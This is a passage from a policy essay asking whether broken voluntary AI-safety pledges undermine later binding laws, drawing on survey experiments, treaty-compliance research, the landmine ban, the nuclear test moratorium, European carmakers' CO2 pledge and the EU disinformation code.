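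One reason is that many people had already made up their minds. Plastic waste and car emissions were familiar topics in Swiss politics, and an accusation is unlikely to move someone who already wants a law. Support was more likely to increase among people on the political right, whose existing views the accusation contradicted most. If AI is similar, a broken pledge would mostly change the minds of people who had trusted the companies. There might be only a few of them, but a legislator could need their support to get a majority.

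Exposure restored support for the carbon tax but did little in Switzerland, and the reason is unclear. Hagmann and colleagues told people a fact about the size of an effect, whereas the Swiss respondents read an accusation, which is easier to dismiss if you distrust the accuser. If this difference explains the results, the six missing safety frameworks should be more persuasive than the argument over Google's model card, because anyone can check whether a document exists. American online workers may also have had weaker opinions about carbon taxes than Swiss voters had about packaging. Neither experiment was designed to distinguish between these explanations.

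### Whether people punish broken promises

Political scientists have studied whether voters punish a leader who threatens another country and then backs down. They call the loss of support an audience cost. Leaders who know they will lose support should be more reluctant to bluff, and other governments should take their threats more seriously. By the same reasoning, an AI company's pledge would be more believable if the public punished companies that broke their pledges.

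Audience costs are hard to measure from history because leaders who expect them avoid making empty threats. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by putting experiments into public opinion surveys, which gave the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. The costs appeared across a wide range of conditions and were larger when the leader had escalated further before retreating.

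If this applies to companies, abandoning a bold promise would harm a company more than abandoning a cautious one. Dropping its pause commitment should then have harmed Anthropic more than neglecting to "prioritise research" would harm a company. Unfortunately, this would also give companies a reason to promise as little as possible, or to word their promises vaguely enough that they can quietly abandon them.

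*The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, a later study, argues that Tomz's results show that audience costs exist but not how large they are compared with the cost of going to war. A leader who loses some approval by backing down might lose more by fighting. The study therefore used two large survey experiments to compare presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

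AI companies also have to weigh the consequences of breaking a commitment against those of keeping it. If OpenAI would have lost less by breaking its commitment to halt, through departing staff and customers, than it lost by pausing training, public disapproval alone would not have been enough to make it stop. No experiment has measured that trade-off for a company.

A threat to act also differs from a promise to hold back. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, which describes a survey experiment building on Tomz's, argues that a public that values consistency should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. That case is much closer to a pause commitment, which a company breaks by going ahead. If voters punish empty threats mainly because retreat looks weak, there would be little reason to expect the same reaction to a company that promised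 to stop and then released its model anyway.

Even when people punish a broken promise, they may not want a law as a result. Voters can remove a president, so their disapproval directly threatens a president who breaks a promise. Most people have no comparable power over the head of an AI company. In the Swiss experiment, people thought much less of companies' promises without changing their minds much about regulation.

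### Habits from weak rules

The more pessimistic theories predict that companies that get used to ignoring pledges will ignore laws too. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tested whether people carry behaviour from one set of rules into another. In their first experiment, 96 people at a Harvard laboratory played a series of games in pairs, repeatedly choosing whether to cooperate. Each player earned 4 units if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other earned more than 4.

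Sessions were randomly divided between two sets of rules. Under the favourable rules, there was a 7 in 8 chance of another round with the same partner, so players could expect seven more rounds. Defecting earned 1 extra unit immediately, but if the partner then refused to cooperate again, the defector lost 3 units in each later round, or 21 on average. Under the unfavourable rules, the chance of another round was only 1 in 8. Defecting earned 2 extra units, and the later loss averaged only about 0.4 units. As expected, most people learned to cooperate under the favourable rules and to defect under the unfavourable ones.

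Everyone then played one-off games with strangers, in which selfishness had no later consequences. In one, a player received 100 units and decided how much to give to someone who had no say. People who had played under the favourable rules gave away 22.7% on average, and those who had played under the unfavourable rules gave 9.5%. The result held in an online version with 237 Americans, where the recipients had not played the earlier games (27.4% against 16.5%). Less than 20 minutes of play under the different rules produced these differences.

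A second laboratory experiment, with 122 people, is more relevant to norm erosion. Players could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had treated another person selfishly. Those who had played under the favourable rules punished selfishness more. So people who get used to defection may become less willing to enforce a standard against others. But the two groups punished low contributors about equally in a game where they had also harmed the person punishing them.

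This result may not apply directly to AI companies. Peysakhovich and Rand had no neutral group, so they can't tell whether good rules made people more generous or bad rules made them less so. Only the second would resemble harm from broken pledges. The effect was also concentrated among people who relied on intuition. The 31 participants in the first experiment who made no mistakes on a short test of trick questions showed no significant effect. A company deciding whether to obey a law consults lawyers and estimates the penalty, so it is probably more like those 31 than the rest.

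The habits may not last long either. Peysakhovich and Rand discuss two earlier studies in which the rules changed partway through so that cooperation was no longer rewarded. Right after the change, cooperation was slightly above its eventual level, then fell quickly as people adapted. But these studies followed good habits under worse rules, and bad habits might take longer to fade under better ones. Peysakhovich and Rand also note that even a brief effect can have lasting consequences if a group could settle into either cooperation or defection, because the first few moves may decide which.

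### Moving to a group with penalties

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) found a more encouraging result in an experiment with 84 people, who played in groups of twelve for 30 rounds. In each round, players chose between a community where members could reward or punish each other and one where they could not. They then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into their community's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the community's members.

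When all twelve players are in the same community, each token a player contributes to the pot returns only about 0.13 tokens to that player, so keeping all 20 gains a player about 17 tokens compared with contributing them. Where members can punish, each token a member spends on punishment takes 3 from the target. Six tokens, from any combination of members, therefore remove the whole gain from keeping all 20.

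In the original experiment, only 37% of players chose the community with sanctions in the first round, but 93% did by the last round, when they were contributing nearly everything they had. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European countries (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). The table gives results for the final round.

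| | Original experiment | Range across the seven replications |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the community with sanctions | 93% | 64% to 97% |
| Average contribution with sanctions, out of 20 | 19.3 | 10.7 to 19.8 |
| Average contribution without sanctions | 3.2 | 1.3 to 3.4 |
| Average earnings with sanctions | 51.4 | 42.6 to 50.6 |
| Average earnings without sanctions | 41.9 | 40.8 to 42.0 |

Results from five of the seven laboratories met all the success criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. The Oxford and Warsaw results were weaker but in the same direction. The initial reluctance to join the community with sanctions did not replicate, because more than half of the players in every laboratory chose it from the start.

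Many players began in a community where selfishness went unpunished, yet they cooperated after moving to one with sanctions. This differs from the findings on habits, probably because the two experiments ended under different incentives. Peysakhovich and Rand moved people into games where nothing rewarded cooperation, so habit had a lot of influence. Players who joined the community with sanctions could lose money by being selfish, which seems to have outweighed what they had learned before.

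If so, a record of broken pledges should do more damage to the next voluntary pledge, such as the White House accord of September 2026, than to a law with serious penalties. The damage to a law with small penalties would fall in between. This fits the earlier comparison of a capped fine with one based on turnover.

The comparison with a law is imperfect because the players chose their own rules and could see what both communities were earning. Those who moved early may have been the most cooperative, although nearly everyone had moved by the end. The players also punished each other directly, whereas an AI company would face a regulator with its own budget and political concerns.

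The early rounds also suggest that legislatures might repeal a new law before its benefits appear if they judge it too quickly. In the first four rounds of the original experiment, members of the community with sanctions earned 36.7 tokens a round, compared with 42.6 for the others, because punishment reduced the earnings of both the punisher and the punished. They earned more than the others only later, once most people were contributing.

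### The missing experiment on AI pledges

Opinion polls can't replace an experiment on AI pledges. If a poll finds that people distrust AI companies and want binding rules, those people may have felt that way before any company signed a pledge. Even a rise in support after a well-known breach would be hard to interpret, because people also hear about new models, accidents and job losses in the same months.

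A good experiment would need at least four randomly assigned groups. The first would read only about the risks of AI, the second would also read that a company had made a safety pledge, the third would also learn that the company had kept the pledge, and the fourth would instead learn that it had broken it. Comparing the last two groups would show the effect of the breach. Comparing the fourth group with the first would answer the more important question of whether making and then breaking a pledge raises or lowers support for a law. Another useful group would read about a company that openly rewrote its promise and gave reasons, as Anthropic did.

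Researchers should measure support for a particular bill with its costs stated, since almost everyone can agree with "regulation" in general. They should also ask whether people expect companies to obey the bill, because someone may conclude from a broken pledge both that a law is needed and that it won't work.

Such an experiment would still share some of the weaknesses of the existing ones, including stakes that are tiny compared with those in AI. In Peysakhovich and Rand's giving game, the 100 units were worth $3.33, so the difference between the groups was about 44 cents. Hagmann and colleagues paid their first participants 50 cents to imagine being policymakers. If the tax were real and people had to pay it, they might favor a cheap alternative more strongly, or they might think harder and recognize it as a poor substitute.

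Individuals are also poor substitutes for companies, which have investors, competitors and legal departments. None of these experiments measured whether a company expects a regulator to enforce a rule. The European Commission's early decisions will be much better evidence of this than any game.

The gap between public opinion and legislation is somewhat easier to bridge, because Malhotra and colleagues included officials and Hagmann and colleagues included people with policy experience. But Hagmann and colleagues accept that they can't know how far the legislative process would limit the effect they found. A modest change in opinion may not be enough to get a bill past committees, lobbying and sometimes a veto. Kolcava concludes that public opinion is unlikely to keep companies in check by itself, and puts more hope in organised campaigns and petitions. Kolcava also suggests that public authorities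 set the targets for voluntary action themselves and attach enforceable provisions that apply if companies miss them, so that a law would not have to wait for public anger.

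## What happened after states broke treaties and shared norms

Governments have broken promises to each other with much more at stake than in experiments, which last minutes and involve a few dollars. Their record suggests that unenforced promises often change little, and that a shared standard can survive many violations if other governments keep calling them violations. Almost none of the research examines how breaking a voluntary promise affects later binding rules. The best evidence on that comes from a few historical cases, including a broken pause on nuclear tests.

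### Whether joining a treaty changed what governments did

Human rights treaties are formally binding, but governments seldom punish each other for breaking them, because a country that abuses its own citizens does not directly harm its neighbours. These treaties therefore resemble AI pledges more than most other treaties do.

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared countries that had ratified human rights treaties with those that had not, using data on 166 countries over nearly forty years. The countries that had ratified generally had better human rights ratings, but that advantage disappeared once Hathaway's regressions accounted for wars, economic development, democracy and each country's starting point. In the table, "worse" means more recorded violations than those factors would predict, and "no clear difference" means the result was not statistically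 significant.

| Treaty or optional provision | What Hathaway measured | All countries that joined | Full democracies that joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | Genocide | Worse | Better |
| Convention against Torture | Torture | No clear difference | Worse |
| Article 21 of that convention, which allows complaints by other states | Torture | No clear difference | Worse |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Fair trials | No clear difference | No clear difference |
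| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Civil liberties | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Optional Protocol to the covenant, which allows complaints by individuals | Fair trials | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Optional Protocol to the covenant | Civil liberties | No clear difference | Better |
| Convention on the Political Rights of Women | Share of men in parliament | No clear difference | Better |

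The one significant result for all countries, on genocide, is weak evidence of harm. If the eight tests were independent, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one would look significant by luck. Without the controls for each country, the genocide result loses its significance, while the torture result becomes significantly worse. No treaty was reliably associated with better practice across all countries. Regional treaties did no better, since the only two favourable results disappeared when Hathaway changed details of the model.

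Hathaway suggests that governments get credit for joining a treaty whether or not they act on it, so joining can relieve pressure for more expensive reforms. This is forestalling, and it resembles what happened in the carbon tax experiments. An AI company likewise gets most of its favourable publicity on the day it signs a pledge, before anyone can know whether the company will keep it.

*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) reached a similar conclusion from data on 153 countries between 1976 and 1999. Governments often ratified treaties as window dressing, and their practices sometimes got worse. But the treaties also made human rights a more legitimate demand worldwide, and activists used that legitimacy to press for real improvements. The paper calls this the "paradox of empty promises".

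Simmons is more optimistic in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, a 2009 book that combines statistics with case studies. Simmons finds that ratification improved rights on average, mainly because people inside the country used the treaty. They could cite it in court, organise around it, or use it to force the government to discuss a subject it preferred to avoid. The gains were largest in countries that were neither stable democracies nor dictatorships, because people in a dictatorship had little chance of succeeding and people in a stable democracy usually had less need of the treaty.

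These three accounts disagree about the average effect, but all are consistent with a treaty working in some countries and failing in others. Hathaway found favourable results only in full democracies, where citizens can put pressure on the government. The text of an AI pledge may therefore matter less than whether anyone close to the company can use the pledge to put pressure on it.

### Whether signing changed anything

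The selection effect complicates all of these studies. The clearest dispute about it concerns money rather than human rights. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for things such as imports. Simmons (2000) studied 133 countries and found that governments that had made this promise were much less likely to impose restrictions.

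Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that the promise might only identify governments that already intended to keep payments open. The IMF encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before they signed, so signatories already differed from other countries when they joined. Suppose that 40 of 100 countries intend to keep payments open whatever happens, and 60 do not. If 36 of the 40 sign and 4 of the 60 do, 90% of signatories will have open payments, compared with 7% of the rest, even though signing changed no country's policy.

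After adjusting for selection, von Stein found that signing had much less effect than Simmons had estimated. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same journal by matching signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and the effect remained. Neither method settles the matter, because matching cannot account for unmeasured differences, such as a finance minister's private plans, and von Stein's method tries to account for them by making assumptions that nobody can check.

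Treaties can also attract governments with bad records. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer found in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation* that governments with very bad records ratified human rights treaties about as often as governments with good ones, because signing was an easy way to look respectable. AI signatories seem to include both types, with OpenAI, which already had a safety framework, signing alongside the six companies with no published framework. Signing a pledge that requires little is therefore weak evidence about a company, much weaker than its conduct over the following year.

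Christopher Fariss (2014) examined a separate measurement problem in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*. Human rights monitors have gained better access to evidence and now count more kinds of treatment as abuse, so a government's rating can stay the same or fall while its conduct improves. Suppose monitors detect half of 100 abuses in one decade and 90% of 70 abuses in the next. They would record an increase from 50 to 63 even though abuse had fallen by 30%. When Fariss adjusted for stricter monitoring, ratifying the Convention against Torture was associated with better human rights practices.

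This matters for AI laws too. Illinois's audits could uncover more breaches in their first year than outsiders ever found under the voluntary pledges, even if companies behave no worse. Any comparison of the two periods has to account for how hard people were looking.

### Which treaties worked

Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies across many kinds of treaty in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They found that most treaties did not achieve what their drafters wanted, with the main exceptions in trade and finance. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a commentary that applies this work to vaccines, highlights the review's finding that enforcement was the one feature within drafters' control that might make a treaty more effective.

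Enforcement here can include mild measures. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, an earlier protocol for a review of this kind, counts public "naming and shaming" as enforcement, along with fines and legal penalties. So the finding does not show that only large fines work, but it does count against promises with no consequences, a description that fits the Seoul deadline quite well.

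The good results may partly reflect selection, because governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already expect to obey. Trade and finance also differ from other subjects in more than their treaties. A country that breaks a trade agreement may face retaliation, and one that restricts payments may frighten off businesses. Hathaway makes this comparison and adds that compliance with the IMF promise is easy to observe. AI companies face market pressure too, but it often rewards an early release more than a careful one.

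Purely voluntary promises between governments have had less attention. The World Health Organization's code on recruiting foreign health workers, adopted in 2010, asks rich countries not to recruit from places with severe shortages. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews in four high-income countries, eleven months and then four years after adoption. Both times, most of the people interviewed said the code had not significantly changed policy or regulation. The paper explains this partly by citing earlier research, which found that countries need a reason of their own to comply, an institution that promotes compliance, and advocates with enough resources to push for it.

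### How one norm collapsed and another survived

Norm erosion is harder to study with statistics because it concerns what everyone accepts as the standard. *Why international norms disappear sometimes* (Panke and Petersohn, 2012) argues that a norm can break down when some states violate it and nobody punishes them, since other states then have less reason to comply. One of its examples is the rule against unrestricted submarine warfare.

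By 1939 more than thirty countries, including Germany, had accepted a protocol that generally barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first warning it and getting its passengers and crew to safety. The rule was precise but dangerous to follow, because a submarine had to surface to give a warning and was most vulnerable on the surface. On the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning, and Germany denied responsibility. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had breached the protocol, but declined to base his sentence on this, partly because the British and Americans had done much the same.

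Percy and Sandholtz (2022) dispute this reading and several others like it in *Why norms rarely die*. They argue that norms can withstand even high levels of non-compliance because each belongs to a larger structure of related rules. Norms that seem dead have usually changed, been replaced or become obsolete, and some reappear decades later. Their argument is a useful warning against treating every breach as the start of a collapse, but they count a norm as dead only if it no longer exists in any form. A norm can survive by that standard and still protect hardly anyone for years, as happened with merchant sailors during the war.

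The norm against torture is the better example of a norm surviving violation. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used brutal interrogation methods and narrowed its definition of torture to permit them. Ryder McKeown argued in 2009 that this had put the norm in crisis. The political scientist Charli Carpenter was not convinced in *death to norms* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), because McKeown relied heavily on the apathy of the American public and had little evidence of how other countries reacted. By then, President Obama had restricted interrogators to the methods in the army's field manual, and Congress made that restriction law in 2015. The serious violation led to a more precise rule, although a treaty against torture had already bound the United States.

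Carpenter did agree that openly declaring that a norm does not apply is different from violating it and denying the violation. If McKeown is right that open challenges do more damage, activists who force a government to clarify its position may provoke the declaration they most want to avoid. Critics of AI companies run the same risk when they demand to know whether a company still considers itself bound by its commitment to pause, because the company may openly say that it does not.

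Governments that are supposed to object to a violation can also benefit from staying silent. Petersohn later used game theory to study the growing market for hired combat services, which a norm against mercenaries is supposed to prevent. In this analysis, once someone has violated the norm, everyone gains by pretending it still holds. The violators keep the services, and the other governments avoid both the burden of punishing them and the embarrassment of failing to. The governments behind the Seoul commitments had a similar incentive, because pointing out the missing frameworks would have drawn attention to the weakness of the agreement they had announced.

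### Withdrawals from the landmine ban

The landmine ban shows that even a binding rule can lose support when a dangerous rival never accepted it. United Nations negotiations had required every state's consent and produced only modest limits on mines, so Canada invited willing governments to agree on a complete ban without the rest. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed in December 1997, and 94 have since destroyed their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

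The norm against landmines influenced some countries that had not signed the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that the United States had produced no new landmines and had used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The association expects President Trump's newer policy to make the ban harder to sustain.

In 2025 the ban lost members for the first time:

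- 27 June: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania give notice that they are leaving.
- 10 July: Finland gives notice.
- 18 July: Ukraine tells the United Nations that it has suspended the treaty.
- 20 August: Poland gives notice. Its withdrawal takes effect six months later.

The five countries that left within two months are all close to Russia, which has used mines widely in Ukraine, and they gave regional security as their reason. This shared threat explains the timing at least as well as the idea that one country's retreat encouraged the next. The same problem of telling imitation apart from a shared cause came up with AI companies' competitor clauses.

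The other members treated the withdrawals and the suspension differently. The treaty allows a member to leave with six months' notice, so the others could only note the five decisions to withdraw "with regret" at their meeting that December. Ukraine could not leave this way, because a withdrawal by a country at war does not take effect until the war ends. It had instead claimed a right to suspend the treaty, which the text does not contain. Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia formally objected, and the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) records the members' conclusion that the treaty does not allow suspension.

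Campaigners helped secure that sentence. Norwegian People's Aid (NPA, 2025), a humanitarian group, had asked for almost the same wording three days before the meeting ended. It warned that tolerating a suspension would put every disarmament treaty at risk. In *States Parties Affirm*, NPA described the negotiations as challenging and the result as a victory for civil society.

The ruling has not stopped the use of mines. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that campaigners' latest annual survey found Ukraine had been using them. The Arms Control Association adds that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines again. But the treaty still has 162 members, only two fewer than before the departures, because Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined. As of December 2026, Global Rift counted no departures beyond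 the original five. It is too early to say whether the members' response helped prevent more, since few other members border Russia.

Companies cannot withdraw from an AI law as states can from this treaty, but the law, like the treaty, does not bind every rival. If a Chinese developer released a dangerous model that American law would have delayed, American companies would ask Congress to relax the law for much the same reasons that Finland gave for leaving the ban.

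### What the research does not measure

To find out whether a broken pledge weakens a later law, a researcher would need to compare binding rules that followed a failed voluntary promise on the same subject with rules that followed a successful promise in similar cases. None of the main studies makes this comparison.

| Evidence | What it compares | Starts with a broken voluntary promise? | Follows a later binding rule? |
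|---|---|---|---|
| Hathaway, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, Simmons | Conduct with and without treaty membership | No | No, it studies the treaty already joined |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Treaties on different subjects and with different designs | No | No |
| Panke and Petersohn | Norms that states violated | No, most were already law | No |
| The landmine withdrawals | Members' reactions to exits and a suspension | No, the treaty is binding | No |
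| The health worker code | Policy at two dates after adoption | Partly, since it changed little | No |

One other line of research looks at effects from one treaty to another. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* uses a statistical model to estimate how one country's ratification of a treaty changes the chance that others will ratify different treaties. In the model, America's ratification of the 1992 climate convention affected whether Brazil would join the landmine ban. This makes it plausible that commitments influence each other across subjects. But the model only covers joining treaties, and a government influenced by another's decision to join might not be influenced by its violations.

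The treaty studies are therefore indirect evidence. They help show when a weakly enforced promise changes behaviour, but they provide very little information about how its failure affects the next rule.

### Voluntary promises that binding rules followed

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 is a closer parallel to voluntary AI safety commitments, because no treaty required it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed within weeks. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. In August 1963 the three governments signed a binding treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

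The broken promise did not prevent a binding treaty, which followed within two years and which all three governments largely obeyed. But it probably affected what the treaty covered. The two sides could not agree on inspections, so the treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, and all three governments continued them. The failure seems to have helped the treaty's credibility on political support and compliance but hurt it on substance. Public fear of radioactive fallout and the Cuban missile crisis also made a treaty more attractive, so the effect of the broken promise is hard to isolate.

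Climate policy is a less encouraging case. In the 1992 climate convention, rich countries accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the wording was too weak to create a firm obligation. By 1995 the members had agreed that this was inadequate, and in 1997 they adopted binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol. The United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it but missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew without penalty. The 2015 Paris Agreement then let each country choose its own target, much as the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds.

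The weak promise led fairly quickly to a binding rule, which governments decided they needed before the promise's deadline had passed. The binding rule then ran into trouble too, but there is little sign that the earlier failure was responsible. Meeting the targets was expensive, major competitors had no targets, and the penalties were too weak to stop a country from leaving if it wanted to. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have predicted this from the depth of the commitment alone.

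European pollution agreements allow a more direct comparison between voluntary promises and the binding rules that followed. *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) examines several of them and finds that governments accepted more ambitious goals when the goals were not legally binding, and that these goals then put pressure on reluctant governments in negotiations over binding rules. The binding rules were prepared more thoroughly and were more likely to change behaviour, provided that negotiators had not watered them down.

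Binding laws on North Sea pollution followed a voluntary declaration whose goals were only partly met. In 1987 the surrounding countries declared that they would halve the phosphorus and nitrogen reaching vulnerable waters by 1995. Most met the phosphorus target, but almost all missed the nitrogen target, which required changes in farming. In 1991, before that deadline, the European Community passed binding laws on sewage and farm nitrates. Several governments were also slow to obey the nitrates law, and the European Commission took some of them to court. Farming was hard to change under both the declaration and the law, so missing the voluntary target may not have caused the poor compliance with the law.

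In all three cases, a binding rule followed within about five years of the voluntary promise. This is only weakly reassuring, because cases where the promise failed and no binding rule followed are easy to overlook. The health worker code is one such case, at least over the four years the interviews covered.

### Conditions that matter for AI

The test ban covered tests that other countries could detect and left out underground ones, which were harder to detect. The IMF promise was also easy to check. Outsiders can likewise see whether a company has published a safety framework, but they can't easily check how well it protects its model weights. If lawmakers respond to broken pledges by regulating only what outsiders can already observe, companies may obey a law that leaves out some of the worst dangers. Kennedy's alternative was to insist on inspections, and the audits in Illinois are a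 modest form of that.

Monitoring is of little use unless people in the country can act on the results. In Simmons's account, these people are citizens, lawyers and activists. For AI companies, they include employees, watchdog groups, members of parliament and plaintiffs who quote a company's own safety statements in lawsuits. American companies face many such people. Z.ai probably faces fewer because independent campaigning is much more restricted in China, and the company has not published a safety framework. Mistral has not published one either, even though it is based in France, where courts and campaigners are free to act. That freedom does not help much if few people in the country have noticed the promise.

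Of these conditions, governments have the most direct control over how they react to early violations. The landmine treaty's members publicly rejected Ukraine's suspension in less than five months, even though they had no power to fine. When companies missed the Seoul deadline, governments largely left it to METR and the Midas Project to point this out. A private group can establish that a company broke its word, but it cannot speak for the governments that accepted the promise. The European Commission can do so under the AI Act, and it could call a company's conduct a violation long before deciding on a fine.

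## Industries where a voluntary agreement came before a law

Other industries are a closer comparison for AI companies than states are, because a government can usually impose a law on an industry that breaks its promise. European carmakers, social media platforms, American chemical companies and chocolate makers all made well-known voluntary promises and fell short of them. The EU later passed laws on what the carmakers and platforms had promised, but no law replaced the chemical companies' programme or forced the chocolate makers to label their products.

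### Carmakers and the 140-gram promise

In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised that by 2008 the new cars its members sold in the EU would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilometre, about a quarter less than the 1995 market average of 186 grams. The Japanese and Korean associations promised to reach the same figure by 2009.

The carmakers faced an explicit regulatory threat. The European Parliament opposed a voluntary agreement in principle and wanted legal limits. In June 1998 the European Commission told Parliament that it would consider binding legislation if the talks with ACEA failed, and in *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) it extended the threat to cover ACEA breaking its promise. ACEA stated in writing that, as long as it kept its commitments, it assumed they were a "complete and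 sufficient substitute for all new regulatory measures" on fuel consumption and CO2. This is the bargain in the model of regulatory threat, and companies rarely state it so openly.

The agreement set an early check for 2003, when the Commission would compare ACEA's average with an indicative range of 165 to 170 grams and consider a law if the industry missed it. ACEA passed with an average of 162.5 grams. But the range was too easy to meet. Steady progress from 186 grams in 1995 to 140 in 2008 would have brought the average down to about 158 by 2003, so the carmakers passed while falling behind schedule. Over the next three years their average fell by less than 3 grams.

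The table shows average grams of CO2 per kilometre, from the Commission's final evaluation in *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010).

| Carmakers | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 | 140 by 2008 |
| Japanese | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 | 140 by 2009 |
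| Korean | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 | 140 by 2009 |

ACEA delivered roughly 73% of the promised cut, missing its target by 12.3 grams of CO2 per kilometre. The Japanese and Korean carmakers came within 3 grams of theirs, partly because the financial crisis changed what people bought in 2009.

One weakness was that ACEA promised an average for the whole association. Its members agreed only to "make every endeavour" to contribute, so a company that did little could leave the work to the others. World Resources Institute's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* also pointed out that the public could not see how the costs would be divided among the companies.

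The Commission gave up on the pledge before its deadline. In August 2006, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment, it was telling carmakers to "substantially increase their efforts" or face legislation. By November it had concluded that the commitments had not delivered what it expected, according to IEMA's *Carmakers reject EU plan for CO2 emissions law* (2006). The Commission announced a law in February 2007, and the EU adopted one in April 2009, nearly eleven years after ACEA made its promise. ACEA's average emissions fell by only 1 gram between 2004 and 2006, then by 14.6 grams between 2006 and 2009. The recession and government schemes that paid people to scrap old cars explain part of the larger drop. The Commission suspects that carmakers were also preparing for the law.

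The law was stronger than the pledge in most respects. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) required the average to fall to 130 grams, set a target for each manufacturer, and charged those that missed it, whereas the pledge had no financial penalty. Until 2018 a manufacturer owed €5 per car for the first gram over its target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company that missed its target by 12.3 grams, as ACEA had, would have owed about €930 for every car it sold.

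But the law did not take full effect until 2015, seven years after the pledge's deadline. European governments had originally wanted an average of 120 grams by 2010 at the latest, and in 2019 new cars still averaged 122.3 grams.

Carmakers mostly complied with the law as written. The European Court of Auditors found in *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024) that only a few manufacturers, mostly of luxury sports cars, missed their targets between 2013 and 2019, and they paid about €20 million in total. Stricter targets then led to penalties of almost €0.5 billion for 2020 and €7.4 million for 2021. The 2020 penalties would have been €12.7 billion without the law's concessions, such as counting each low-emission car more than once.

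Compliance did much less for the climate than these figures suggest. Between 2009 and 2019, emissions in the official laboratory test fell by 16%, but those on the road fell by less than 7%, because manufacturers exploited loopholes in the test. Real-world emissions started falling steadily only in 2020, when tougher targets and subsidies brought many more electric cars onto the market. An AI law that relied on standard safety tests could fail in the same way if companies trained their models to do well on those tests.

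The industry has also pressed the EU to relax the law. In 2023 the EU agreed that new cars should emit no CO2 from 2035. In December 2025 the Commission proposed lowering that to a 90% cut, according to Padeanu, in *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035*. In November 2026 a European Parliament committee voted 48 to 30 for an 87.5% cut, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). Lawmakers can therefore also rewrite a legal duty when it is about to become expensive, but this is considerably harder than dropping a voluntary commitment. The EU change has already taken most of a year and needs public votes, whereas Anthropic could withdraw its pause commitment on its own.

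### Platforms and the code on disinformation

In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed the EU's first code of practice on disinformation. They promised to cut off advertising money from sites that spread falsehoods, label political adverts, close fake accounts and help researchers. The European Commission warned that it might propose a law if the results were poor, but the code had no numerical target comparable to 140 grams. In 2020 the Commission found that companies applied the code inconsistently and that there were no good indicators of whether they had achieved anything.

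In June 2022, companies and other groups signed a much more detailed code with 44 commitments and its own performance indicators. In October 2022, four years after the first code, the EU adopted the Digital Services Act. Since August 2023, the Act has required the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society and to pay for independent audits. Platforms that break the rules can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The first code's failure was only one reason for the Act, which also covers matters such as illegal goods and hate speech.

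Twitter (now X) withdrew from the code in May 2023. The other major platforms stayed, and in February 2025 the European Commission recognised the code under the Act, with effect from that July, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing remains voluntary, but the Commission can count full adherence as a suitable way to reduce risk, and auditors now check each year whether signatories keep their commitments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar role under the AI Act.

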